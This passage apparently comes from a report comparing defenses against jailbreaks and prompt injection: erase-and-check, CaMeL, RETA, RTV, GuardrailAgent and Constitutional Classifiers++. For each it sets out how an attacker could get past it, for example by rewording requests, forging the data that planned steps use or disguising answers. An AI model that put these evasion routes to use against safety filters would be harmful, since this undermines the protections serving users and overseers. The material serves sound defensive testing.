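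Suppose the filter flags a plain request, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end to get it through. Erase-and-check removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to d, and runs the filter on each version. One of these versions must be the original request, which the filter flags. This guarantee holds however the attacker chose the added tokens and however much computation the search used. But it depends on the filter flagging the plain request, so if the filter misses 8% of plain requests, the guarantee covers only the other 92%.

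The number of versions grows quickly if the attacker may add tokens elsewhere. The counts below are for an input of 200 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 3,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | More than 10²⁷ |

Checking more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the filter had an independent 0.1% chance of flagging each version of a harmless text, it would block about 2% of harmless texts with 21 versions and 98% with 3,811. Versions of the same text are far from independent, so the real rates would be lower, but the tester has to measure them.

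The guarantee does not cover paraphrases, because erasing parts of a rewritten request cannot restore the version that the filter recognizes. The defense may still catch a paraphrase, but the proof does not ensure it. When retesting a certified defense, testers should therefore check that the software does what the proof assumes, measure how well the filter handles plain requests, and devote most of their effort to perturbations outside the proof.

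For prompt injection, a system can instead limit what outside data can make the agent do. CaMeL plans the agent's actions before the agent reads any outside data. If the user asks for a summary of the week's mail, the plan might be to read the messages and write a summary. An email that tells the agent to forward a file can't add that step, whatever its wording. RETA trains a model to follow a similar rule, but the model sometimes breaks it after reasoning correctly. CaMeL builds the restriction into the system, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgment when the model reads the data.

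The defense protects the plan's steps but not the data they use. False information in an email could still end up in the summary, and if the plan takes a payee's account number from an invoice, a forged invoice could supply the wrong one. A tester should therefore attack this data as well as try to add new steps.

The restriction also makes some tasks harder or impossible. If the user asks the agent to handle whatever requests are in the facilities inbox, the right actions depend on messages that the agent hasn't read when it makes the plan. He and colleagues left CaMeL out of their comparison because existing benchmarks don't test such designs fairly. In some benchmark tasks, planning ahead makes the injection irrelevant, while in others the agent has to plan without information it needs. A fair test would use tasks in which the agent has to act on outside data that can also mislead it.

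### What an attacker would have to change

The attack success rates of these repairs aren't comparable because the goals, models and attackers differ. It is more useful to compare what an attacker would have to do differently after each repair.

| Repair | What the attacker would now have to change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| RETA | Make the injected task seem to follow from the user's task, or get the agent to act against its own reasoning | Strongest attack 7.5% on Qwen and 5.0% on Llama; designers' tests |
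| Gemini 2.5 with the warning | Overcome both the training and an instruction placed after the attacker's text | 6.2% in one scenario; developer's test |
| RTV | Stop the refusal while keeping a normal internal profile, or switch to fluent language | 7% for optimized tokens; 42% of PAIR prompts undetected; designers' tests |
| GuardrailAgent | Move away from the stored requests, strategies and answers | 4.9% with unmodified attacks, 1.4% with synonyms; designers' tests |
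| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Disguise the request and also the answer, even when read in context | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming |
| Erase-and-check | Reword the request instead of adding tokens to it | Proof for additions up to a stated length |
| CaMeL | Falsify the data that planned steps use instead of adding a step | Restriction built into the design |

An attacker can easily reword a request, so repairs that rewording can get around need the most testing with paraphrases and other semantic changes. These include erase-and-check, despite its proof, as well as RTV and GuardrailAgent. Disguising a chatbot's answer is harder, because the attacker has to get the chatbot to write in a form that the classifier can't recognize but the attacker can still use. CaMeL leaves the attacker the least freedom over the agent's actions, because adding a step to the plan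 would require changing the user's request, which a prompt injector has no access to.
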